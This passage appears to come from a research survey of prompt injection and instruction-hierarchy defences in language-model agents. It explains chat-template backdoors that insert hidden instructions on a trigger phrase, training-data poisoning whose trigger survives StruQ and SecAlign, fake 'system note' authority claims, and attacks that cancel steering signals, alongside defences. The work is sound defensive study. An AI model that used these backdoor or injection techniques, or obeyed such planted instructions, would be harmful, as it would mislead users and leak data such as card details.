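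Another of their attacks exploited the fact that Cline recognised tool calls by tags in the model's ordinary text. In the demonstration, the user had told the agent to print any injected instructions instead of following them. The model detected the injection and printed it, and Cline then executed the printed text as a tool call.

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and the makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to mitigate the attacks.

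### Chat templates that add instructions

The chat template also writes control signals, and for many open-weight models it is a small program that runs before every request. People often download these models as GGUF files, which contain the weights, the tokenizer settings and the template. Developers typically release full-size weights, which volunteers then compress and publish as GGUF files, so users often get the template from someone other than the developer.

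Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied what a malicious distributor could do by changing only the template. Let T be the original template, m the conversation and h a hidden instruction. The altered template T′ produces

- h followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase
- T(m), if it does not

The hidden instruction goes at the start of the system-level text, before anything the operator wrote. The trigger can be a phrase users are likely to type anyway, so the attacker does not have to be present. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can be hundreds of lines long.

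Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions with the original and the altered template, with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the trigger were both present. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than 2 points on average. The wrong answers were fluent; for example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become "a medical doctor", when the correct answer was a priest.

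Larger models are better at following instructions, and they generally followed the attacker's hidden instruction more faithfully too. Accuracy under attack was 19.2% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.2% for the one with 70 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it fell from 17.2% for the smallest model to 2.0% for the largest.

In another test, the hidden instruction told the models to include the attacker's web address in their answers. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment, and 67% when it was encoded. The researchers repeated their tests for three of the models on four inference engines (the programs that run models), and the results differed by less than 5% on average.

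The study's first version, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, covered only question answering, and the expanded version added agents. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time on two models and 19% on a third, compared with at most 0.8% when the trigger or the altered template was missing. Putting delimiters around tool results as a defence made no measurable difference, because the hidden instruction was not in a tool result. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent a test customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs and completed the purchase normally.

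Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models. The models passed its automated scans, and the researchers then removed them. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, but the altered templates used only standard features of the template language. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, also found that Hugging Face's checks missed such changes, and that a language model they used as a judge caught only a small fraction.

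When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, said users are responsible for deciding which models to trust.

There is no evidence so far that attackers are using this method. In *Trust at Inference Time*, an article from the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson describes a scan of about 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 distinct templates, and Hodgkinson found nothing malicious in them. Hodgkinson calls template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited".

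### Why training on ranks cannot help

A model's output depends only on its input. If a real user message and a relabelled piece of a web page produce the same sequence of tokens, the model gives each possible reply the same probability in both cases, regardless of its training.

Suppose a model follows 95% of the instructions it receives at user level and 5% of those it receives at tool level. Training it to respect ranks might reduce the tool-level rate to 1%, which would help against ordinary injections. An attacker whose text arrives at user level would still succeed 95% of the time, and training that made the model more obedient to users would raise that rate.

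Defences against forgery fail for the same reason. The role markers are genuine, so the tokenizer has no forged markers to split. Edelman's detector compares the role a model perceives with the role the software recorded, and it finds no mismatch because both are "user". The model can still refuse a request that is harmful whoever makes it, as Claude Code did when the harmful step was visible. But many requests, such as forwarding a contract to a new address, are dangerous only when they come from the wrong person.

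### Recording where text came from

The harness can prevent an escalation by storing the origin of each piece of text and using it whenever it rebuilds the input. For text that an agent writes itself, a cautious rule is

rank of new text = lowest rank among the texts it draws on

Under this rule, a task that an agent copies from a project's setup notes stays at tool level when it reaches a subagent. *AGATE* (2026) proposes a similar system that records the source, channel and session of files, tool results and delegated inputs. In this design, text does not gain authority just because an agent wrote it.

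*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports a small synthetic test in which an attacker tried to plant a false statement in an agent's memory. The attack always failed when the statement came directly from a low-ranking web source, but always succeeded when the statement passed through a trusted tool and took on that tool's rank. Tracing the statement back to its original web source reduced the success rate to zero again. But the same ranking also made the agent reject a true correction from a low-ranking source.

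The rule is hard to apply to a language model because any part of the input can influence any part of the output. Strictly applied, it would give the lowest rank to everything an agent writes after opening a web page, including a sensible plan for the user's task. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that distrusting all derived text could prevent much of an agent's useful work, and that labels can get lost when a model paraphrases or combines its sources. Memory adds to the difficulty. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes an attack that stores harmless-looking fragments in separate interactions and relies on the agent's memory to combine them later, so each fragment needs its own label.

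The tracking also has to cover every route between agents. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), a tracking layer blocked a critical action that one agent requested after another had read an untrusted instruction, but this works only if the agents communicate through the layer. *DelegateGuard* (2026) recommends that the trusted programs that fetch data, called connectors, also label it, and that the system block unlabelled data from leaving by default. In its tests, none of 45 attacks succeeded when the agents had only the permissions they needed, but 30 succeeded after the researchers allowed one extra external destination for convenience.

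### Checking templates and logging the final input

Templates are easier to check because they are short programs that anyone can read. An operator can use a tool that Fogel and colleagues released to extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it with the developer's original. Testing the model with sample questions is much less reliable, because an altered template produces the same input as the original until someone types the trigger.

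Many operators change templates for good reasons, so a modified template does not prove an attack. An operator can review a customised template once, store its hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), and refuse to load any version with a different hash. A scanner could also look for code that adds a system instruction depending on what the user wrote, though an attacker could disguise such code.

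In *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Fogel (2026) calls for developers to sign their templates cryptographically. A signature would let users detect any later change by a distributor. It would not show that the template is harmless, and volunteers who adapt templates would need signatures of their own.

Logs can reveal both kinds of fault if they record the input at the right point. The request that leaves the harness shows which role each piece of text received. Li and colleagues found their 282 sources this way. They also want makers to publish a "context manifest" that lists every source a harness loads, its role and how long it lasts. But an altered template adds its instruction after the request leaves the harness, so the harness's log would look normal. To catch this, the operator has to record the final sequence of tokens on the server that runs the model.

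## Ranking operators above users by training and by system design

Even when the software labels every message with the right role, the model has to give the operator's instructions more weight than the user's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. A sentence on a web page could direct such a model as effectively as one from the company that deployed it.

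Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the sources of text in a prompt and trained a model to follow the ranking. System messages ranked highest, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier output and tool results.

### Compatible and conflicting instructions

A model that ignored everything below the system message would resist injection but be useless, because users mostly write instructions. Wallace and colleagues therefore distinguish aligned instructions, which fit the higher-ranking ones, from misaligned instructions. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant, a request to speak Spanish is aligned, while a request to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned. A question about fluid dynamics is also misaligned because it has nothing to do with selling cars, even though it breaks no rule. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can still proceed, and otherwise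 refuse.

To build aligned examples, Wallace and colleagues had a language model write requests with several parts, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split them into those parts. They then distributed the parts across the system and user messages and trained the model to answer as it would if the whole request were in the system message.

For most misaligned examples, the researchers trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranking instruction. For tasks such as translation, they obtained these answers by adding a system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded cases where the injection still worked, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the added message. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections that fooled the first,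 and placed these in search results. They again trained the first model to answer as it would have without the injection. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned.

Training thus favoured answers that completed the higher-ranking task, with or without an attack. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a similarly fine-tuned model that had seen no hierarchy examples. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to attacks they had left out of training, such as jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser, improved by up to 34%. Describing the ranking in the system message, without training, was much less effective.

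The trained model refused more harmless requests than the comparison model did when the requests looked like jailbreaks or asked about the system message. On the other tests of over-refusal, it did almost as well.

### A user who claims to be the operator

OpenAI has since split the top rank in two. System messages now come from OpenAI, and the operator writes developer messages, which rank second. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for conflicts formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Going down the ranking, the set of acceptable responses becomes

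- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does

Suppose a shop's developer message puts the model in customer mode and forbids it to state wholesale prices. A user says they own the shop and asks the model to switch to staff mode, list the wholesale prices and answer in Spanish. The developer message has already limited the acceptable set to responses without wholesale prices, so the request for them has no effect. The set still includes many responses in Spanish, so the model should reply in Spanish that it can't give the prices.

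The claim to own the shop doesn't change the result, because it came in a user message and has only a user's authority. A real owner can edit the developer message. The model also has to apply the rule to each instruction separately. If it treated the user's message as a single constraint, no acceptable response would satisfy it, so the model would drop the request for Spanish too.

The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, follows the same principle. An instruction has the authority of the message that contains it. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. The model should not let commands, moral appeals or logical arguments in a lower-ranking message change its reading of a higher-ranking one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes in the August 2026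 edition, and none of them concerns this ranking.

The root rules in the *Model Spec* rank above every message. In one example, a genuine system message announces a "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies, but the model still refuses a request that breaks a root rule. Anthropic's ranking for Claude is looser, and He and colleagues describe it as "explicitly non-strict".

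A role label isn't always enough to decide whether a model should follow an instruction. If a user pastes in an article without reading it closely, an instruction hidden in the article gets the same authority as the user's own. If that instruction is to search the user's email and forward the results, the *Model Spec* recommends that the model do the rest of the task and ask whether the user meant to include this part.

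Wallace and colleagues give an example of a false claim of authority, in which the user's message included a "system note" saying that the usual rules did not apply to this chat. The comparison model revealed a secret password from the system message, while the model with hierarchy training refused. Guo and colleagues tested a similar attack, a fake system message that hands authority to the attacker. Their training improved resistance to it, although the attacks used in training came from a different source.

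### Rewarding the model for keeping to the ranking

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every response. A language model acting as judge can make mistakes, and the model in training may learn to exploit them. The researchers therefore chose tasks that a short program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret, writing valid JSON or including a certain word. These tasks are easy on their own and become hard only when instructions conflict.

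Each task has a fixed high-ranking instruction and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. An attacker model without safety training writes a message for the slot and tries it on the current version of the model being trained. A check shows whether the response broke the high-ranking instruction, and the attacker revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and training rewards the answers that pass the check. The attacks get harder as the model improves.

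A model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing everything, so in some tasks it fails if it refuses a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as one for a password that the higher-ranking message describes as not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

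The table shows the effect of the full training on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of the model o1 | 71% | 66% |

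The perfect score on the internal test is limited evidence of robustness because the attacks were fixed in advance. Guo and colleagues also recruited 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. For each combination of model and type of task, the people who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. Participants broke 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they averaged more attempts per task on the trained model (52, compared with 33). When the same model checked each answer for violations in a second pass, the figure fell to 7.1%.

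Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack the finished one. The attacking model's success rate kept rising as it trained, so an attacker with more time would do better. The check on each answer lowered the success rate on all three types of task.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) extends the use of programs to producing both the right and the wrong answers for training. It creates conflicts between two text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each instruction.

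### One field for instructions, another for data

StruQ and SecAlign use a simpler, two-level ranking. The input has one marked field for the instruction and another for data, and the model should never obey anything in the data field. This suits an application that summarises or classifies documents, but an assistant's user messages can't be treated as data, because the model has to follow users' instructions when they are compatible with the operator's.

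Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, describe how both methods train a model. Each example has an instruction in the first field and a text in the second, with a rival instruction added to the text. StruQ fine-tunes the model to answer the first instruction. SecAlign also uses the answer to the rival instruction, as an example of what to avoid. It minimises

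−log σ( β × [ log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)) ] )

Here x is the input, y₁ is the answer to the real instruction, and y₂ is the answer to a rival instruction. π is the model being trained, and π₀ is a copy of the model saved before this training. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as y₁ becomes more probable relative to y₂. This method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

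According to Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, SecAlign's developers reported that it produces a gap between the log-probabilities of good and bad answers 2.8 times as large as ordinary fine-tuning does. Chen and colleagues tried to make Llama3-8B give users a phishing link, using an injection that combined several known tricks. The attack succeeded every time without a defence, 39.4% of the time with StruQ, and never with SecAlign. Meta SecAlign, which Damianakis and Psounis list as SecAlign's successor, is available with open weights.

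### Hierarchies with many levels

Two to four levels are too few for some products. A group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, all of whom write user messages. A coding agent may load one instruction file for a whole company and another for a single project.

Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama-3.1-8B on five levels: the platform's rules, the operator's system prompt, a user's saved preferences, the user's message, and data from tools. A different pair of reserved tokens marks each level. The training data covers conflicts between all ten possible pairs of levels.

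The method extends DPO by subtracting a margin inside the σ function, so that serious violations require a wider gap between the right and wrong answers. If level i should win against level j, counting from 0 at the top, the margin is

0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

When a tool result conflicts with the platform's rules, the margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. When it conflicts with the user's message, the margin is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3. Training therefore pushes much harder against a web page with instructions to override the platform than against one with instructions to override the user.

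The new method raised the share of conflicts that the model resolved correctly from 24.5% to 83.8%. Standard DPO reached 81.4%, but it made the model refuse 12.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 5.7% for the new method. The model did best on conflicts between the platform's rules and tool data, at 97.5%, and averaged only 71.9% on conflicts between neighbouring levels.

Much of the trained model's improvement over the original probably comes from learning the new format. The original model had not been trained on the markers and gave an empty response to about half of the conflicts. When Bolliger and Jäger presented the same conflicts as plain text, the original model resolved 66.0% of them and the trained model 79.3%.

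Training a model on a fixed number of levels also won't suit every product. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead attach a number to each instruction and explain at the start of the prompt which numbers take priority. The operator's software can then create as many levels as needed without retraining the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In the coding tasks, the model had to write a working program while following conflicting rules about indentation and names, each with its own number. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of all tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5 reports over 99% on some tests with two levels.

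A single mistake fails the whole task. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the coding tasks, which have six winning rules on average. A model that followed each of six rules 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 61%. Accuracy also fell as the number of levels rose, and strict scoring does not explain that drop. With the number of winning rules held constant, accuracy was 7 to 24 points lower on tasks with twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts than on tasks with six levels and no conflicts.

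The exact numbers also seemed to affect the results, though only their order should have mattered. In a version where the largest number takes priority, Zhang and colleagues changed each number by at most 3 without changing the order. For five of the six models, 8 to 17% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse, though some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

These numbers are control signals written as ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could give a malicious instruction a high rank by writing the number next to it. They tested only prompts without attacks and assumed that trusted software had set every number. An operator using this method would therefore have to stop users and web pages from supplying their own numbers.

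### Learning the ranking by a shortcut

A model can pass hierarchy training without learning the ranking. In many conversations, the system message comes first and the attack comes later. If all the training examples follow this order, a model that always obeys the earliest instruction will get them right but fail when the order changes. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the ranks in their tests so that models could not infer an instruction's rank from its position.

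A model may also use writing style to judge which instructions rank higher. Bolliger and Jäger trained one version of their model with the top three levels merged into one, so it had no examples showing that the platform's rules outrank the operator's. It still resolved most conflicts in favour of the platform's rules, apparently because it recognised them by how they were written. The operator's prompt and the user's saved preferences have no distinctive style, and when those two conflicted, the model was right only 51.1% of the time. Ye's results on role confusion suggest that a model that recognises platform rules by their wording might also accept a forgery with the same wording.

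Another version learned to refuse too often, rejecting 57.6% of harmless prompts. It had the markers but lacked an additional signal inside the network that identifies each token's level. A test that counted only successful attacks would have made this version look safe.

Developers can make shortcuts less useful by varying the order, wording and type of task, and by including harmless examples that resemble attacks. Guo's tasks do much of this, and the model trained on them also improved on kinds of conflict absent from its training. Bolliger and Jäger trained and tested on a more uniform, English-only set of prompts, and did not test attacks designed against their method.

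### A trigger that outlasts the training

An attacker who can add examples to the training data can train the model to make an exception to the ranking. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by poisoning 2% of 100,000 examples for fine-tuning a model to follow instructions. In each poisoned example, the prompt contained a second instruction between two copies of a trigger phrase, and the target response answered that instruction instead of the main one. The second instructions were harmless, so the responses did not look dangerous.

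Chen and colleagues then trained the models with StruQ or SecAlign on about 20,000 more examples. The table shows the attack success rates on the phishing task.

| Model | Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Combined tricks | 100.0% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Trigger | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Combined tricks | 52.6% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Trigger | 100.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
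| Llama3-8B | Combined tricks | 100.0% | 39.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Trigger | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% |

The trigger probably survived because the later training never included it. A model can learn to ignore every rival instruction in the training examples and still obey one that comes with the trigger. Edelman's hand-built network had a similar weakness, since its safe and unsafe versions gave the same answers in ordinary conversations.

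Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, this attack requires access to the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it by publishing a useful dataset with some poisoned examples or by working as a paid data labeler. A developer who knows where the data came from is less exposed. But testing the finished model with ordinary injections will not reveal the problem, as the zeros in the SecAlign column show.

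### Passing on only numbers and choices

Adaptive attackers have defeated many defences that rely on training. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. The design builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model chooses the actions without ever seeing the untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that can't take any action that matters. In the original pattern, the quarantined model can store its output, such as a summary of an email, in a variable. The privileged model can then have the software show the variable's contents to the user without reading them itself.

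The pattern fails when the privileged model's task depends on the content of the text. For example, it can't choose a product from reviews it isn't allowed to read. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model report back, but only with whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. It can send several values at once, but the developer limits the length of any list of values because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a sentence.

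Their shopping agent shows how this works:

1. The privileged model opens a product page, from which the software has removed the customer reviews.
2. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is.
3. The software calculates the median of each set of numbers and counts the reviews.
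4. The privileged model decides whether to buy, using these figures and the rest of the page.

Even if an injected review takes over the quarantined model completely, the model can output only one of 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of numbers, none of which is an instruction. Taking the median limits the damage further. If four honest reviews score 7, 8, 8 and 9 and the attacker's review scores 0, the median is still 8, while the average drops from 8 to 6.4.

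The second agent schedules meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots, and the privileged model compares these with the user's calendar. A description of the meeting goes into the calendar through a variable that the privileged model can't read. Any other agent that later opens the calendar would read that description, so it would need its own protection.

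The third agent fixes software bugs. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the type of bug from a list of about fifty, along with the numbers of the suspicious files and lines. A planner that has not seen the report proposes three repairs. A quarantined judge that has seen it picks one by returning its number, and the privileged model carries out that repair.

| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
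|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, so a cleverer injection would not change them. No words from the untrusted text reach the privileged model. This holds for any model, even one trained on a poisoned trigger, because the trigger can't pass through the restricted types. But the guarantee depends on the software rejecting any output of the wrong type. Jacob and colleagues enforce this with a feature of model services that forces the output into a fixed format.

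The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Bug reports explain in words what went wrong, and much of that explanation doesn't fit into a category and some line numbers. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a set of fields that worked for this agent. The shopping and scheduling agents lost nothing, because a score or a time slot captures most of what they need from the text.

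The guarantee covers instructions, but an attacker can still supply false information. A seller who posts dozens of glowing fake reviews will raise the median without any injection. A false bug report can send the agent to the wrong file, where it may make a needless change. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem because it does not change the agent's task.

CaMeL also extends the Dual LLM pattern. According to Jacob and colleagues, it adds security policies and capabilities, which are permissions attached to pieces of data. A policy could let an agent summarise a contract for the user but stop it from emailing the contract to a stranger. CaMeL does not return the content of untrusted text to the privileged model, so it would have trouble with tasks like choosing a product from its reviews. Damianakis and Psounis point out that such guarantees cover how an agent chooses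 its actions and where its data can go, but the model itself remains as easy to confuse as before.

### Checking attribute tags and target rewards

Operators could protect other control signals the same way. The quality scores, target rewards and preference weights in the earlier cases are numbers, and a mode is a choice from a short list, so the operator's code can check them before they reach the model. The code would take each value from the operator's settings or from a menu, never from the text of a message, and would reject any request whose value failed the check.

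| Control value | Accept | Example to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score on HelpSteer's scale | A whole number from 0 to 4 | 40 |
| Preference weights | Numbers of at least 0 that add up to 1 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| Target reward | A number within the range of scores in the training data for that quality | A harmlessness target of 40 |
| Mode | A mode that this deployment allows | An unsafe mode in a public chatbot |

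The weights in the second row add up to 1, so a check of the total alone would accept them. In Rewards-in-Context, the negative weight would become a target far below any used in training.

Training may cover a wider range of values than an operator wants to allow. SteerLM learned toxicity scores from 0 to 9, but a public chatbot needs only 0. The check should enforce the narrower of the two ranges. It should also cover combinations of values, because two values can each be common in the training data but almost never occur together. A score of 4 for helpfulness with 0 for correctness would be an example.

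If only the operator's code can set a value, an impossible value means that the code has a fault or that someone has tampered with it. Rejecting the value reveals the problem, which silently replacing it with the nearest allowed one would hide. Rejection would be a poor choice if outsiders could set the value, because they could stop the service by sending a bad one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes a similar arrangement for ordinary settings. System and developer messages can have a separate settings field, which the application fills in and the model never writes. The October 2025 edition gives the maximum length of a reply as its example.

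A quarantined model could also choose a control value. Suppose an assistant should match the formality of the letters it answers. The quarantined model reads each letter and returns a formality score from 0 to 4, and the operator's code checks the score and writes the tag. A malicious letter could cause a reply in the wrong tone, but it could not set a different attribute or an out-of-range value.

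No one seems to have measured how well such checks work for attribute tags or target rewards. The checks also cover only the official field, so a user can still type a line such as "quality:0" into a message, and the model may respond to it. An operator can test for this by adding such lines to ordinary messages and measuring whether the answers change. If the answers do change, the operator can filter out the lines, train the model to ignore them, or use a model that receives the value through an input separate from the text.

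## A control channel that text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that receives control signals through an input separate from the text. They used this input from the start of pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues did with their "good" and "bad" labels.

### From text to 844 units

Mancelle's control signals describe the passage that comes next. To get these descriptions, the researchers used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at any one token, and many of them respond to a recognisable topic or style. The researchers prepared the training data in five steps:

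1. They cut each document into segments of 128 Gemma tokens and ran each segment through Gemma alone, so that its features could not reflect earlier text.
2. They recorded the highest value that each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features reached anywhere in the segment.
3. They dropped features that were very rare, very common or hard to interpret, which left 16,261. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged which ones made sense and agreed with human inspection on about 80% of a sample of 150.
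4. They grouped features with similar descriptions. An average segment still activated 423 groups, many of them generic, so they chose the groups that best covered the data with at most 100 active per segment. This left 844 units.
5. For each segment, they randomly chose how many units to show the model. They marked up to 48 of the most active units as present and up to 48 others as absent, and left the rest unspecified.

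Mancelle has an encoder and a decoder, each with 27 layers. The encoder reads the units, and the decoder reads the text and predicts the next token. Every decoder layer can read the encoder's output for the current segment through cross-attention. No connection runs the other way, so the text can't change what the encoder computes from a given set of units. The units also have their own vocabulary, so a user can't type one into a message. The user's text can still affect which units the model itself predicts.

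### Why the researchers spliced documents

A model could learn to ignore this second input, because earlier text often reveals what comes next. Let C be the text so far, Y the next segment and F its units. Castillo and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss on a segment is H(Y | C) for a model that ignores the units and H(Y | C, F) for one that uses them, where H measures the remaining uncertainty. The benefit of using the units is the difference:

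I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Suppose the text so far leaves two equally likely topics for the next segment. A unit that names the topic removes one bit of the model's uncertainty. If there were 1,000 equally likely topics, it would remove about ten bits.

To make the text less predictable, the researchers cut documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations, so an article about volcanoes might continue as a recipe. At these joins, they marked as absent the units that the original continuation would have activated most strongly compared with the new one. In this example, the encoder would receive cooking units marked as present and volcano units marked as absent, and the decoder could predict the recipe only by using this information.

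In a comparison of smaller models, splicing made steering about 12% stronger at the highest setting without reducing fluency. It made little difference to how well the steering withstood attacks.

### Steering a reply

After each segment, Mancelle normally predicts the units for the next one and feeds them to its encoder. An operator steers it by replacing these predictions with units for a chosen concept. The software can find those units by comparing texts that contain the concept with texts that don't, or by matching a one-sentence description of the concept to the descriptions of the units. A strength setting determines how far the concept's units replace the predictions, from 0 to 6, where 6 is complete replacement.

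Castillo and colleagues tested 100 concepts, each with the same ten unrelated questions. With the concept "loans and mortgages", one of Mancelle's replies equated the price of Kobe beef with "the balance on a high-interest corporate loan". GPT-5.6 Luna scored how clearly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Human raters matched Luna's score 60% of the time and each other's 54% of the time, so Luna's scores are noisy but about as reliable as human ones.

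Mancelle averaged 1.31 with units derived from examples. Two open models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, scored 1.19 and 1.21 when an instruction in the prompt named the concept, a difference within the noise. Both were trained on over 20 times as many tokens as Mancelle and wrote more fluently.

The researchers steered away from a concept most effectively by reversing the concept's units. When they instead described the concept's absence in a sentence, the replies expressed the concept more, apparently because the matching step still selected the units for that topic.

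### Trying to cancel the concept

The researchers then attacked the steering by adding text to the user's question, aiming to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the answer readable. This attack tries to cancel the effect of the operator's signal, which itself stays in place. To forge a signal directly, an attacker would need access to the encoder's input.

They used three attacks on 50 of the concepts:

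- In an automated prompt search, a language model proposed up to eight additions per concept, and the search kept a proposal only if it lowered the concept score.
- A small language model learned by reinforcement learning to write additions of 64 tokens. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each concept and each method of steering.
- An optimiser adjusted four input vectors that did not have to match any real token. No user could type these vectors, but they give an idea of how far a very strong attack on the input could go.

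For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, on the same kind of steered conversations they had used for Mancelle. One version received the concept as an instruction in its prompt, and the other received SteerLM-style tags, a list of up to four attributes with levels from 0 to 10.

| Model and signal | Concept score before attack | Score kept, prompt search | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Score kept, optimised vectors |
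|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 1.33 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 1.16 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained on prompt instructions | 1.66 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained on SteerLM-style tags | 1.26 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary prompt | 1.24 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, ordinary prompt | 1.22 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

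The figures for the trained attacker cover only concepts that the model expressed clearly before the attack. A concept counts as broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 while fluency fell by no more than 0.5. When the researchers restricted the optimised vectors to mixtures of real tokens, Mancelle kept 91 to 92% of its score, the Pythia model with tags 42%, and the one with instructions 33%.

Added text weakened the tags much less than it weakened ordinary prompts, but the optimised vectors removed about two thirds of the tags' effect. These tags mostly named topics, so a score for helpfulness or toxicity might behave differently.

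Mancelle's lead also depends on the attack. After the prompt search, the Pythia model trained on instructions still expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle, at 1.41 against 1.23. Castillo and colleagues point out that it helped this model to receive its instructions in the same form in training and in the test. Mancelle scored higher under the stronger attacks, with 1.06 against the Pythia model's 0.56 when the vectors were optimised.

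All the attacks on Mancelle used the highest strength, where the chosen concept fixes the units for the reply. They therefore tested whether the decoder keeps following the units when the text conflicts with them. They provide little evidence about lower strengths, where the units depend partly on the model's own predictions.

### Early training or a separate channel

Mancelle and Pythia differ in their pretraining data as well as their design, so the researchers trained Mancelle-400M and an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data. Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51. The ordinary model reached 0.93 with the best method that still produced readable text, which was fine-tuning it separately for each concept. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

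However, the ordinary model started with less steering and kept about the same share of its original score as Mancelle-400M. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method produces stronger steering from the same data, but weak evidence that the steering is harder to cancel.

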